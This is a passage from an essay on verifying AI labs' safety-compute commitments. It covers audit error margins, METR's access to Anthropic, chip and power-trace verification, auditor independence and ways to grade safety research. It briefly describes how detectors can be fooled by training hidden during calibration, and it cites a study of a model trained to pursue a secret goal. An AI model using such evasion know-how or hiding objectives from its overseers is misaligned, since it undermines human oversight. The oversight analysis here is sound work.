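Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure could verify a real slowdown, since labs would then be under heavy pressure to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure.

Their summary of this claim doesn't say what the percentage is a percentage of. It could mean 6 percentage points of the lab's total compute or 6 percent of the figure the lab reports, and the two are very different when the floor is small.

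| Meaning of "6 percent" | Reported safety share of 5% could really be | Reported safety share of 25% could really be | Reported capabilities share of 15% could really be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 percentage points of all compute | 0% | 19% | 21% |
| 6 percent of the reported figure | 4.7% | 23.5% | 15.9% |

Percentage points seem the more likely meaning. The proposal is mainly about how much capabilities research a lab could hide from its auditors, and the size of a secret data centre doesn't depend on the lab's safety budget. A drafter should plan for this meaning in any case, since it is the less favourable one.

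If a lab could mislabel all 6 points as safety work, it could meet a 5 percent floor without doing any safety research. To guarantee 5 percent, a drafter would have to require a reported 11 percent, and to guarantee 25 percent, a reported 31 percent. Mislabelling would also weaken a cap. If capabilities research got 21 percent of compute instead of 15, the longest possible delay for the example lab would fall from 13 months to about 10.

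Auditors can reduce that error for a floor, however, by examining safety jobs far more closely than everything else, since these are a small part of what a lab runs. If they rule out mislabelling in those jobs and the whole 6 points is hidden compute, a reported 5 percent is still 4.7 percent of the real total, and a reported 25 percent is 23.5 percent. A small floor is therefore worth having even with imperfect audits, if the auditors start with the safety jobs.

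### What outside evaluators can see at Anthropic

The nearest thing to such an audit is METR's work at Anthropic, which has already caught mistakes. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the evidence was inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", an error that nobody outside could have found from the published summary.

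METR received much more information for its autumn assessment. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic provided metrics on several stages of training, the training compute in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models and interviews with staff. An auditor would need some of the same information to check the share of compute used for safety, but METR was studying how fast capabilities were advancing. No outside evaluator appears to have published a check of Anthropic's 6 percent figure.

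Access to private records also lets an evaluator judge whether a public statement is fair. In a case described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A commitment with a trigger also needs someone who can judge whether the trigger has been met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

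The public still saw little of METR's best evidence, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the autumn assessment. Anthropic said it withheld confidential details that could help its rivals move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning.

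A newer arrangement has narrower limits. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. It also named the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and mentioned a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes and can demand redactions only in categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

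This is a good basis for checking a compute commitment, except that Anthropic names compute information as an example of what it can't share publicly because it is commercially sensitive. A drafter should get the lab to agree in advance never to redact the safety share, its definition or the auditor's error estimate.

Evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). For a compute share, repeatable would mean that a second team could get nearly the same percentage from the same log.

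### Measuring the chips themselves

Researchers have been looking for ways to check compute without trusting the lab's log since well before anyone proposed these disclosures. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in their memory. The developer would keep enough records of each training run to prove where those weights came from, and inspectors would check a sample. If a lab used 1 percent of its chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who examined 300 random chips would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the chips used, regardless of how many chips the lab had. Shavit also wanted governments to track chip sales, since inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about.

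*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, proposes a larger role for cloud companies. These companies already know how many chips a customer rents and how heavily it uses them, so they could keep records and verify some of a lab's claims without reading its code. This works less well for a lab that owns its data centres.

Newer methods need less cooperation from the lab. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a sensor around a chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training models or running them. A detection program learned to recognize the permitted work, which was idling and running models. It then flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. When training alternated with permitted work, the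 program caught all 188 episodes, usually within a few seconds.

It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for alarms on many chips at once. A worse problem is that if the operator secretly trains a model while the program is learning what permitted work looks like, the program can miss later training with no sign that anything is wrong. Inspectors would therefore need to supervise that first recording closely.

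Cryptography can establish which model a lab ran. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system that lets a provider commit to one model and then prove that each answer came from it. Anthropic says such proofs could help verify that labs are complying with pacing requirements. They would be most useful for checking whether a lab used a particular new model before a waiting period ended.

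*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a method that doesn't require chips that both sides trust. Devices copy data from the network, and a separate, disconnected facility examines the copies. The field is growing, and *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss methods like these. But *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the tools aren't ready to deploy. Until they are, a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting down data centres.

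Even if these tools worked perfectly, they would leave a large gap in checking a compute commitment, because none of them can detect what the work is for. A training run for deception research draws much the same current as one that makes a model better at coding, and agents doing capabilities research look like any other running model. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes growing interest in tools that confirm a data centre is only running permitted models. Those tools would suit a complete pause on training, but a safety floor lets training continue, so inspectors would have the harder task of establishing what a training run did.

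The chip-level tools are most useful for finding hidden compute and catching false entries in the log. People, or AI classifiers that people trust, still have to judge the purpose of each job.

### Confidentiality, cost and independence

Labs will object that compute figures reveal their plans. This objection is weak for a single percentage, which doesn't reveal the size of the fleet, and Anthropic has already published one. It is stronger for figures published every two weeks, since rivals could infer from a sudden jump in capabilities compute that a big training run has started. The lab could give auditors the figures immediately and publish them three months later. But three months is a long time during a takeoff, and a conditional commitment among labs would need a faster channel to a shared auditor.

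The detailed log is far more sensitive, and an auditor holding logs from several labs would attract thieves. METR (2026) reported two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key for public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses. It would be safer to keep the logs on the lab's machines, have auditors work there as METR's team now does, and let them take away only totals and findings.

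The largest labs could easily afford audits. METR's autumn assessment took about half a person-year. A permanent team of 50 auditors, at a generous $1 million each, would cost $50 million a year, or about an eighth of 1 percent of Anthropic's compute spending at its recent rate. Finding 50 people who understand frontier research and don't already work at a lab would be much harder.

Independence is harder to ensure, because even an unpaid evaluator needs something from the lab. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR runs on donations but depends on AI companies for access and free use of their models. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. But Anthropic could turn down individual requests during the autumn assessment, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason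 to soften its criticism.

There is good evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes an experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues in Gujarat, India, where factories hired the firms that audited their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. A regulator could make the same three changes to compute audits by choosing the auditors, paying them from a fee charged to the labs and sending a second team to repeat part of the work.

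### Whether the research was any good

A lab could pass all these checks and learn nothing about alignment. It might put its weakest researchers on the work, repeat each experiment ten times when three would do, or pick unambitious topics that an auditor will approve quickly. Compute accounts measure what went into the research, so judging the results requires other evidence.

The random sample of projects is an easy place to start. Outside researchers could read the same 30 projects and grade each one on whether it asked an important question and whether the result would change how anyone trains or tests a model. Mixing in projects from universities and other labs, without telling the graders which are which, would give them a basis for comparison. An agent could redo a few of the experiments to see whether it gets the same results.

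Planted flaws provide a more objective test. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data. An outside body could regularly plant flaws in copies of a lab's current model and record how many the safety team finds, how long it takes and how much compute it uses. The results would be noisy. If a team found 12 of 20 flaws, its true success rate could be from about 36 to 81 percent, so a rise to 15 the next quarter would be weak evidence of improvement. If it found 60 of 100, the range would narrow to roughly 50 to 70 percent.

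Several other measures could come from records that the lab already keeps:

- how often monitors catch agents that testers have told to misbehave
- how many safety methods the lab uses in its next model, and whether they still work there
- how often real incidents involve a kind of failure that the safety team had not predicted

Labs would learn to do well on any measure that decided whether they had kept their commitment. A lab could ask for easier planted flaws, or adopt trivial methods in its next model to raise the count. Good research also often fails, and a rule that punished failure would push safety teams towards topics where they expect to succeed. The commitment should therefore remain one of compute, with these results published alongside it. If a lab doubled the share of compute it gives to safety and its safety team got no better at finding planted flaws over the following year,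 the next negotiation should cover what the team is working on before anyone asks for more chips.
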